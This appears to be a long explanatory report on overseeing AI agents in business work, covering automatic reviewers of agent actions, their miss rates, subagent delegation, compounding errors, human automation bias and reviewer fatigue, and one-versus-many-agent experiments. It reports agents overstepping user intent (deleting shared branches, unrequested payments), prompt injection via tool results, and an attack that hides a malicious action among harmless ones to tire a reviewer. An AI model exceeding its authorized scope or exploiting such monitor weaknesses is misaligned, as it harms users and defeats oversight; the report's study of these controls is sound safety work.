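In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused versions of a program's code, and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. Auto mode is meant to block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only local copies. In the accounts department, the clerk might write "sort out this invoice" and the agent might request a payment of $4,800. The clerk's words do not clearly authorize a payment, so a reviewer following the same policy should refuse it, and the agent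 could place a hold instead. The clerk would see a notice of the refusal and could still approve the payment, but would see no prompt for actions the reviewer allowed.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It removed the results because they may contain a prompt injection, which is hidden instructions meant to turn the agent from its task. So if the agent finds an email in which the buyer accepts the delivery charge, the reviewer has to judge the payment without seeing that email.

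OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives a shortened transcript that includes relevant tool results, and it can look things up itself. It also has less to review, since it handles only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it denied, four ended with the agent finding a safer route and three with a question to the user. The sandbox settings, rather than the reviewer, therefore governed most of the actions, and the paper cautions that the reviewer cannot judge anything that happens inside the sandbox.

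AWS's guide says that fixed rules, rather than a model, should determine how risky an action is, because untrusted content could mislead a model that reads it. The difference partly reflects the kind of work. A coding agent can write too many different commands for any list of rules to anticipate. A payment has a payee, an amount and an order number, which ordinary code can compare with the company's records. An accounts department can therefore use rules for many of the checks that a coding agent needs a reviewer to make.

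### What the first error rates show

Anthropic tested auto mode on a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, and the full process blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, or about 40. Anthropic also tested 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the process missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of the overreaching ones. The slower check thus removes most of the false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through.

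The false-alarm rate is known much more precisely than the miss rate. With 10,000 actions, the true false-alarm rate is likely to be between about 0.3 and 0.5 percent, allowing only for chance. With nine misses in 52, the usual 95 percent interval for the miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The 52 cases are enough to show that the reviewer catches most actions of this kind but still misses a substantial share. They are too few to establish whether a company should expect one miss in eleven or nearly one in three.

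More cases chosen the same way would narrow the interval but leave the sample biased. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter and to decide what the reviewer should receive, so the process may do worse on new cases. The cases all come from Anthropic's staff using a coding agent, so they are weak evidence of how well the process would work for payments.

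A company would also need to know how often its agent overreaches. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach. At the published rates, the reviewer would block about eight of them, miss about two and block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly five in six blocks would be false alarms. If overreach were ten times as common, the reviewer would miss about 17 of the 100 overreaching actions, and most of its blocks would be correct.

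In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this problem independently in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, and the requests often didn't make clear whose files the agent could delete. The automatic reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that put them out of scope appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful person with the same information could have approved many of them too.

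The researchers added one sentence to each request, stating which objects the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions. The miss rates fell to 8 percent for Claude Code, 20 percent for Qwen Code and between 20 and 26 percent for Codex, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Stronger models had brought no such improvement. In a common test across several models, tool results cut misses from 9 to 2 percent with the added sentence but made no improvement without it. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence in place, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

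Yang and colleagues used tasks designed to be ambiguous, a different reviewer model and only 24 actions, so their 54 percent for Claude Code does not mean that auto mode had deteriorated since Anthropic measured 17 percent. The sentences they added were also complete and correct, which a clerk's instructions may not be. Still, the improvement was large in all three products, and adding such sentences takes little effort. "Find out why this invoice is $500 too high; you may put it on hold and ask the buyer, but do not pay it or write to the supplier" gives a reviewer far more information than "sort out this invoice".

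Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a lower miss rate of 7 percent, down from 12 percent before improvements. The 7 percent figure comes from synthetic attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research, so it cannot be compared with the 17 percent for real overreach. Anthropic also reports that auto mode did at least as well as human approval in its tests, but it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

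### When one agent instructs another

Delegation makes it harder for a reviewer to compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes. Suppose the clerk asks an orchestrator to find out why the invoice is too high. The orchestrator concludes that the delivery charge is fair and starts a subagent with the instruction "pay invoice in full". That instruction appears in the subagent's conversation where the user's message would normally be. A reviewer that received only this conversation would find that the payment matched the request exactly, although the clerk never asked for a payment.

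Anthropic therefore runs its reviewer at three points. Before the subagent starts, the reviewer examines the proposed task while it can still compare it with the clerk's own words, and it can refuse the delegation. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same rules and checks as the orchestrator's, and the harness ignores any looser permission mode in the subagent's settings. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines what it did and what it reports, because a subagent with a legitimate task may have encountered a prompt injection while working.

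The check on a subagent's returned report is weaker than the check when the task is delegated. If the reviewer finds a problem in the report, Anthropic's system still delivers it to the orchestrator, with a security warning at the top. The warning may keep a false finding from spreading through the team, but it does not recover a payment the subagent has already made. An irreversible action has to be stopped at the delegation or at the tool call. Anthropic's published error rates do not cover delegation separately, so it is unknown how reliably the reviewer catches an instruction like "pay invoice in full".

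A company can also put a person at the handover between agents. AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* recommends a checkpoint there, so a reviewer can correct a value before it reaches the next step. For a payment, the approval request should show the clerk's original question beside the orchestrator's instruction, so the clerk can see if an inquiry has turned into a payment.

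## What theory predicts about divided work and human supervision

Every extra agent, reviewer or approval takes time and costs money, and simple theory gives a rough idea of what a company should get in return. The calculation starts with the length of the task, because an agent that rarely makes a mistake on one step can still often fail a task with twenty steps.

### How errors compound

Suppose resolving an invoice dispute takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰. That is 82 percent if each step is 99 percent reliable, and 36 percent if each step is 95 percent reliable.

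If a checker catches and repairs half the errors before the next step begins, the error rate per step falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the task succeeds 60 percent of the time. This assumes that the checker never spoils a correct step.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 28 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
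| 99.5% | 90% | 139 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. An increase from 99 to 99.5 percent adds only half a point on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that an agent finishes half the time.

All these figures assume that errors at different steps are independent. Without independence, the average reliability of a step is a poor guide to how many tasks finish without error. In a process with 20 steps, each 95 percent reliable, 95 percent of invoices go through correctly if every step fails on the same 5 percent, perhaps the badly scanned ones. If each error falls on a different invoice, the errors spoil every invoice. Real tasks lie somewhere between these extremes.

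Independence can fail in the harmful direction because the agent loop returns the model's past output to its context. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake stays in an agent's working history and distorts later steps, which reuse it as if it were correct. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, allow for this with a more general formula for the chance that a run of N steps avoids failure:

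S = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

Here λₜ is the chance that the run fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. The simple calculation is the special case in which every λₜ equals 1 − p. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent that ran on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may have come from harder files, on which any edit was likely to fail.

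Dependence between errors can also raise the success rate on long jobs. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test built by the software company Postman, gave 19 models jobs that require a series of dependent requests to business software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of single subtasks. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35 percent of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7 percent. One likely reason is that a model that handles the early parts of a job also tends to handle the later ones. Another is that the grading checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on, so a run can pass without getting all 20 right. The test can't separate the two effects, so the gap overstates how far the errors depart from independence.

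Recovering from errors also matters. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. If nobody removes errors, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If an error has a 25 percent chance of being removed at each step, about 60 percent survive. The researchers chose these numbers for illustration, but the practical lesson is that a company can gain a great deal by finding errors sooner, even if the agent makes just as many.

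Agents don't always act on evidence of an error, even when it is in the record of their work. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover from errors.

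*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. It concludes that runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. For a company, the 36 percent is best read as a warning about long tasks rather than a forecast for a particular agent.

### The case for one agent

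Splitting a task shortens each agent's part, but Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that it creates a worse problem than that of long runs. Yan, who works at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, used the example of copying the video game Flappy Bird. One subagent misunderstands its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them.

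Sending both subagents the original request doesn't fully solve this problem, because the request's meaning also depends on the orchestrator's conversation with the user and its earlier tool calls. Yan therefore advised developers to share the full history. Even then, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may clash in style. Yan wrote that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicting decisions give bad results.

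The same thing could happen with the invoice if one subagent drafted a letter disputing the delivery charge while another scheduled a payment of $4,800. Each would have decided whether the company owes the $500 without telling the other. Yan's default was a single agent with one continuous history. When a task grows too long, a separate model would compress that history, which Yan admitted is hard to get right. Yan based the argument on engineering experience and gave no measurements.

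Ten months later, Yan (2026) revised this position in *Multi-Agents*. He still objected to several agents making changes in parallel, and called loose networks of negotiating agents mostly a distraction. But Cognition had begun to use teams in which one agent makes the changes and others advise it. In one such team, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 percent of them severe. Cognition sells both Devin and the reviewing agent, and Yan gives no figures for false alarms or missed bugs.

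According to Yan, the reviewer works best when it has not seen the coding agent's history. This seems to conflict with the 2025 advice to share everything. Yan argues that a model makes poorer decisions as its context grows, and that a reviewer that starts fresh can question things the first agent took for granted, including a mistaken instruction from the user. The reviewer makes no changes, so its different view can't produce conflicting work. The coding agent then uses its fuller history to decide which findings to act on.

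Yan also described a manager agent that divides a large job among child agents. This setup took more work than Cognition expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context for, and their instructions relied on information the children had not been given. By default, child agents didn't pass on discoveries that were important to the other children.

### What a message can lose

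Yan's argument concerns actions. A theorem from information theory supports a similar conclusion for answers, even when every agent is honest and competent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem, known as the data processing inequality, to agents that pass each other messages. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M a message that an agent writes from C for a colleague.
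2. The writer knows about Y only through C. Anyone who already has C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M.
3. Write I(Y;C) for the amount by which C reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(Y;M) for the same quantity with the message. It follows from step 2 that I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).
4. Suppose the colleague has the best possible rule for answering from M. An agent with C could write the same message to itself and apply the same rule, so it can do at least as well. The lowest error it can achieve is therefore no higher: Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

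Suppose buyers accept half of the delivery charges that suppliers announce. An agent that can read the whole email thread knows whether this buyer accepted, which is one bit of information, and can always be right. A second agent that receives only the message "supplier announced a $500 delivery charge" learns nothing about acceptance, so its best guess is wrong half the time. The message "buyer never agreed to the charge" would keep everything that matters for the decision. The inequality allows for this, since the two sides can be equal. A team can therefore match a single agent if its messages contain everything relevant, but the sender has to know what will be relevant.

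The theorem compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but real models don't use a long context perfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃, in which some relevant information is missing, masked or buried among distractions. M still carries no more information than C, but it can carry more than C̃. If a single agent overlooks the buyer's email on page 40 of its context, a subagent that reads only the emails and reports the answer in one line may well do better.

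A team can also outperform a single agent by using more reasoning tokens, which the comparison holds fixed. In their own tests at equal token budgets, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent generally did as well as teams or better. The comparison also requires C to contain everything the team knows. In a business, the files may not fit into one context window, or one department's agent may not be allowed to read another department's records. In either case, no single agent has C.

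### What a team can gain

The most obvious benefit of a team is speed. If searches of the order system, the warehouse records and the email archive take ten minutes each, three agents finish in ten minutes, while one agent needs thirty. The gain disappears when each search depends on the result of the one before.

Agents searching in parallel can also find more than a single agent would. If one agent has a 60 percent chance of finding the decisive email, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of three independent agents finds it, because all three fail only about 6 percent of the time (0.4³). The agents are unlikely to be fully independent if they run on the same model and try the same search terms, so it makes sense to give them different places to look. Somebody must also recognize the right email among the three reports.

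Separate contexts can save tokens. In the earlier example of the agent loop, one agent processed 135,000 input tokens in twenty calls. Two agents with ten calls each would process a total of 85,000, because neither has to process the other's history. The orchestrator's own calls offset part of this saving, and messages between agents can lose information, as Tran and Kiela describe, so dividing the work is most useful when a subagent only needs to return a short answer. Yan made this point in 2025 about Claude Code, whose subagents at the time mostly answered questions while the main agent wrote the code.

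Independent checking has the largest benefit in theory. Suppose a payment needs approval from two agents, and each wrongly approves 5 percent of bad invoices. If their errors are independent, both approve only 0.25 percent. But suppose 2 percent of bad invoices come with a forged email that deceives every agent. If each agent's overall error rate is still 5 percent and their errors are otherwise independent, both approve about 2.1 percent of bad invoices, over eight times as many. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) proves limits on how far such double approval reduces errors, and the proof has to account for correlation between them.

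A second agent is therefore a weak check if it receives only the first agent's report. It needs independent evidence, such as the purchase order itself or information from a phone call to the supplier. People who supervise machines may not be a reliable source of this evidence, because they have weaknesses that psychologists studied long before language models existed.

### The ironies of automation

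In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers handled normal operation and people were expected to take over in an emergency. The designer may see the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much as possible. The operator must then monitor the machine and do whatever tasks the designer couldn't automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

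Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at operating the plant. Whoever takes over also needs a current picture of what it is doing. Operators on manual control came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has to act with almost none of it. Emergencies are unusual by definition, so they call for more skill than routine operation.

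Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. Making operators write down readings did not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it an impossible task to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do, since a person has no good basis for judging whether a given decision is right.

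A clerk who approves an agent's invoices faces many of the plant operator's problems. After a year of approvals, the clerk may have forgotten how a particular supplier words its price rises. When the agent flags a strange case, the clerk has not read the emails that led up to it. But most invoices, unlike problems in a power station, can wait until tomorrow, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Letting the clerk put a payment on hold removes the pressure that made the operator's job so hard.

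Bainbridge's remedies included automatic alarms, machines that fail obviously, and automatic shutdown where that is cheap and simple. They also included having operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

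### Automation bias

Even attentive, skilled people may rely too heavily on a machine's advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. Training and instructions did not prevent it. The related problem of complacency, or insufficient monitoring, appeared when several tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

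These studies predate AI agents, but they bear on two common proposals, reminding the clerk to check carefully and adding a second approver. The review gives little reason to expect the reminder to work. If both approvers see the agent's recommendation first, they may make the same mistake for the same reason, as the two agents did with the forged email.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

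*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person needs attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the field to judge an agent's work. Handing work to the agent gives the person less practice in using them, and long sessions of approval prompts are tiring. So the more the agent does, the less able the person becomes to notice when it goes wrong.

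AI agents add a feedback loop that the plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers often train models on human feedback and may count approvals as a sign of success. A tired overseer approves fluent, confident summaries without much thought. If those approvals enter the training data, later models may produce more summaries of that kind, which are even easier to approve, without anyone intending it.

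The evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper is uneven. It comes partly from people's accounts of their own work and partly from research on other uses of AI, such as a study that recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Together with the older work on automation, this evidence makes a decline in skill plausible. It doesn't establish how fast a clerk who approves invoices would lose the ability to check them, or whether an hour of manual work a week would prevent that loss.

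They propose remedies in six groups. The invoice examples below are illustrations.

| Group | One of the remedies | Example for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a view before seeing the agent's | Clerk enters "pay" or "dispute" first |
| Decision design | Review related actions together | One screen shows the day's holds |
| Behavioral monitoring | Plant known errors | A test invoice has a wrong total |
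| Training and exercises | Do the task without AI regularly | Clerk matches some invoices by hand |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Two clerks share the approval queue |
| Role design | Separate oversight from benefit | The buyer doesn't approve the payment |

Some of these measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring the overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may like a system less when it makes them think harder. Planted errors also conflict with Bainbridge's older warning that artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it. A company could reduce that risk by telling clerks that it plants errors and pointing out each one immediately afterwards.

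Having reviewers record their own view first changes what a good approval request looks like. AWS advises developers to show reviewers the agent's reasoning and sources, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can anchor a person's judgment. A request can account for both by showing the clerk the order, the invoice and the emails first, and the agent's recommendation only after the clerk has entered a decision. This takes longer, so it suits large or unusual payments better than routine ones.

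Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but say no screen design makes up for a shift that is too long or a clerk who doesn't know the work. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on to produce them if the preferences come from worn-out overseers.

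### A reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, a company has to decide where to spend it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this into a formula. A guard, which is software that scores the risk of each proposed action, either allows the action or escalates it to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of escalations so far:

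r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C escalations. Each escalation beyond C lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. If C is 25, the catch rate is 90 percent at the thirtieth escalation and 30 percent at the sixtieth.

Suppose a fraudulent payment is the sixtieth request of the day, and 30 of the requests before it were harmless holds. If the company lets the agent place those holds without asking for approval, the payment becomes the thirtieth request, and the clerk's chance of catching it rises from 30 to 90 percent. However, the clerk no longer sees any mistaken holds before they go through.

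Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or should have been blocked. The safest escalation rate was between the extremes, because escalating too few actions let dangerous ones past the guard and escalating too many exhausted the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when escalating everything |
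|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The result comes from a simulation in which Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to people's behavior, and the benefit of escalating less follows largely from that assumption. With a capacity of 125 or more, the simulated reviewer would never tire on this set, and escalating everything would be safest. The formula also has no term for rest and unrealistically assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect. Turan labeled two-thirds of the actions dangerous, a far higher share than an accounts department would expect. The percentages therefore mean little for a real company, which would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a day.

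In the model, an attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard escalates 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40 percent chance of success. If the guard escalates only 26 percent, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. Turan notes that security specialists already knew of this tactic and that earlier researchers had modeled reviewers who tire.

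Together, this model and the compounding calculation give a reason to use human checks sparingly. If an agent is 95 percent reliable per step and a clerk with a capacity of 25 checks reviews all 20 steps of every invoice, the clerk catches every error on the first invoice and begins to tire during the second. By the fourth, the catch rate is close to 20 percent, and the chance of a correct result has fallen to about 45 percent, compared with 36 percent with no checker. If the clerk checks only the payment, the same capacity covers 25 invoices. That single check has to catch any mistake from the earlier steps, so the clerk needs the original documents as well as the agent's summary.

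## Experiments comparing one agent with several

A team of agents can benefit from searching in parallel and checking work independently, but it can also lose information that agents leave out of their messages. A company can't determine from theory which effect is larger for a given job, so researchers have given the same tasks to one agent and to several. Their results range from large gains to large losses for teams, partly because the tasks differ and partly because many teams had more computing power than the single agent.

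### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose three agents debate an invoice dispute for two rounds, calling the model six times, while a single agent answers with one call. If the team does better, the debate may have helped, but so may the five extra calls. Giving the team a better model, an extra tool or more careful instructions would also make it hard to tell whether the debate helped. A fair test therefore keeps the model, tools, prompts and amount of computation equal and changes only how the agents are organized.

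The budget is the hardest of these to equalize. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six ways to measure it: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of separate attempts, and calls to outside tools. No test can equalize all six at once, so the paper proposes a one-sided rule. A tester may attribute a gain to communication between agents only if the system without communication had at least as much budget as the team. To rule out a gain, the tester need only show that a system without communication did equally well with no more budget than the team.

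In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzes, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time on average across 14 combinations of model and test. A simple majority vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7 percent of the time, and a debate among the five was right 71.5 percent of the time. The gain over a single attempt came from asking five times, and the debate reduced that gain by about three points.

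Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies in this way. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt and was also tested against several independent attempts. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared against the several attempts. Most of those 53 advantages over a single attempt were small enough to have been chance. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the share is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but it is a good reason to check how much compute the single agent was allowed to use whenever a study reports a gain from teams.

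### Results across six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons. The latest version covers 260 configurations, up from the 180 they summarized in January 2026. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using each model as a single agent and in the four team layouts (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid). They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout. The table gives team results as changes relative to the single agent's average score.

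| Task set | Work | One agent | Best team layout | Worst team layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research questions for a junior analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Email, calendar and customer records | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
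| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The 80.8 percent gain is a relative increase, from 34.9 to 63.1 percent of questions, or 28 percentage points. The average change across all layouts and task sets was −0.3 percent, but almost none of the individual results were close to that average.

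Kim and colleagues use the agents' logs to explain the extreme results. A financial question may need news, company filings and an estimate of the effect on operations. Three subagents can research these separately and the orchestrator can combine their findings, whereas a single agent works through them one after another and tends to treat them superficially. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents. Only the crafting required work, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

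The teams had more computation available than the single agent, although Kim and colleagues write that they matched the total number of steps. Their settings stop a single agent after 10 steps but allow the three subagents of a centralized team up to 45 between them, and they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this makes the teams' losses more convincing, because they lost despite using more computation. The gain on financial questions is harder to interpret, because independent agents, which never communicate, already achieved a gain of 57 percent, about seven-tenths of the centralized team's gain. Most of the improvement therefore required only more agents working in parallel, and coordination accounts for at most the rest.

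### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results to predict when a team is worthwhile. The part that matters most here combines the single agent's score, P, with the number of agents, n:

(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + n)

The equation measures P in standard deviations above or below the average. Adding agents raises the predicted score when the bracket is positive, which requires P to be below 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17. That corresponds to an ordinary score of roughly 45 percent. A team has many failures to repair below this threshold, but above it the team mostly repeats work that one agent would have got right and has the added overhead of exchanging messages.

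The figure is a rough guide and shouldn't decide a borderline case. The 95 percent interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie well to either side. The term that describes falling returns has a p-value of 0.105 after allowing for there being only six task sets. Kim and colleagues call the falling returns their most robust finding, but the p-value they cite, 0.004, is for the coefficient on the single agent's score alone, which shows only that tasks that suit one agent also tend to suit teams.

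The software and command-line tasks provide better support. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, at least one team layout beat the single agent when the single agent scored below 45 percent, and none did when it scored 45 percent or more. For example, the small model GPT-5 nano repaired 5 percent of software faults alone and 35 percent in a centralized team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70 to 50 percent. Each score comes from only 20 tasks. Taking the best of four layouts also favors the teams, so the result is more persuasive above the threshold, where all four layouts failed to beat the single agent.

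### Tools, errors and predictions

Kim and colleagues also report that using a team hurts performance more on tasks with many tools, because coordination uses up tokens that the agents need for using the tools. The evidence for this penalty is weak. Workbench has 16 tools, the most of any task set, and a decentralized team did slightly better there than one agent. The equation's term for efficiency and tools is negative, and single agents are the most efficient design, so the term, taken literally, counts against single agents on tool-heavy tasks. The term is also not statistically significant once the analysis allows for the small number of task sets (p = 0.205). A company with a dozen connected business systems should test for a tool penalty rather than assume one.

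The study reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams, whose orchestrator checks the results, 4.4 times. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralized teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. A central check therefore seems to protect a team from doing worse than one agent, a smaller benefit than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests. The independent teams were also an extreme case, because nobody compared their agents' answers.

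The equation picked the best of the five designs for 87 percent of the configurations that Kim and colleagues did not use to fit it, compared with 20 percent for random choice. Yet its cross-validated R² is only 0.373, so it explains about 37 percent of the variation in scores. It can do better at picking designs because ranking them is easier than predicting their scores. For example, an equation that predicts 40 percent for one agent and 50 percent for a team chooses correctly even if the real scores are 60 and 62 percent.

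The 87 percent applies to new configurations of task sets that were used to fit the equation. Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on web-search tasks with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid layout would be best for all three, at 56 percent, but the hybrid teams scored between 39 and 44 percent. A centralized or decentralized team was best each time, at 48 to 50 percent. The main experiments used 2025 models, which current models far surpass. If the threshold still holds, many tasks on which a team helped in 2025 are now above it, and teams now help on harder tasks instead.

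### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more strictly in an experiment published in April 2026. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The tasks were multi-hop questions, which require finding several facts in succession, such as a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. The table gives average accuracy over two question sets and four models (a Qwen, a DeepSeek and two Gemini 2.5 models). In the sequential team, each agent solves one step and passes on its result. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

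| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason in any arrangement. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent's accuracy was three points higher than the debate's. At 10,000, their accuracy was almost the same, but the single agent used far fewer of its available tokens.

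Each design correctly answered some questions that the other got wrong, which the averages don't show. On 1,175 of the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names as the single agent. This sometimes led the team to an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often the team strayed from the question.

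Tran and Kiela predicted that a team would catch up if the single agent could no longer use its context well, and they tested this by damaging the text. When they replaced 70 percent of it with random words, the sequential team did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to a cluttered inbox, the single agent still did better. None of these agents had tools, so the experiment is good evidence about reasoning over a given text but weak evidence about finding the text in the first place.

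### Accuracy and token cost over ten task sets

In *Do More Agents Help?* (June 2026), Fu, Fang and colleagues rebuilt six published team designs on a common framework, BenchAgent, and compared them with a single agent. Every system used GPT-4.1 and ran three times on 3,302 tasks from ten sets covering mathematics, reading, programming, following instructions and looking things up.

| System | Correct | Tokens per task | Tokens relative to one agent |
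|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 | 1.27 |
| One agent | 76.7% | 23,713 | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 | 1.39 |
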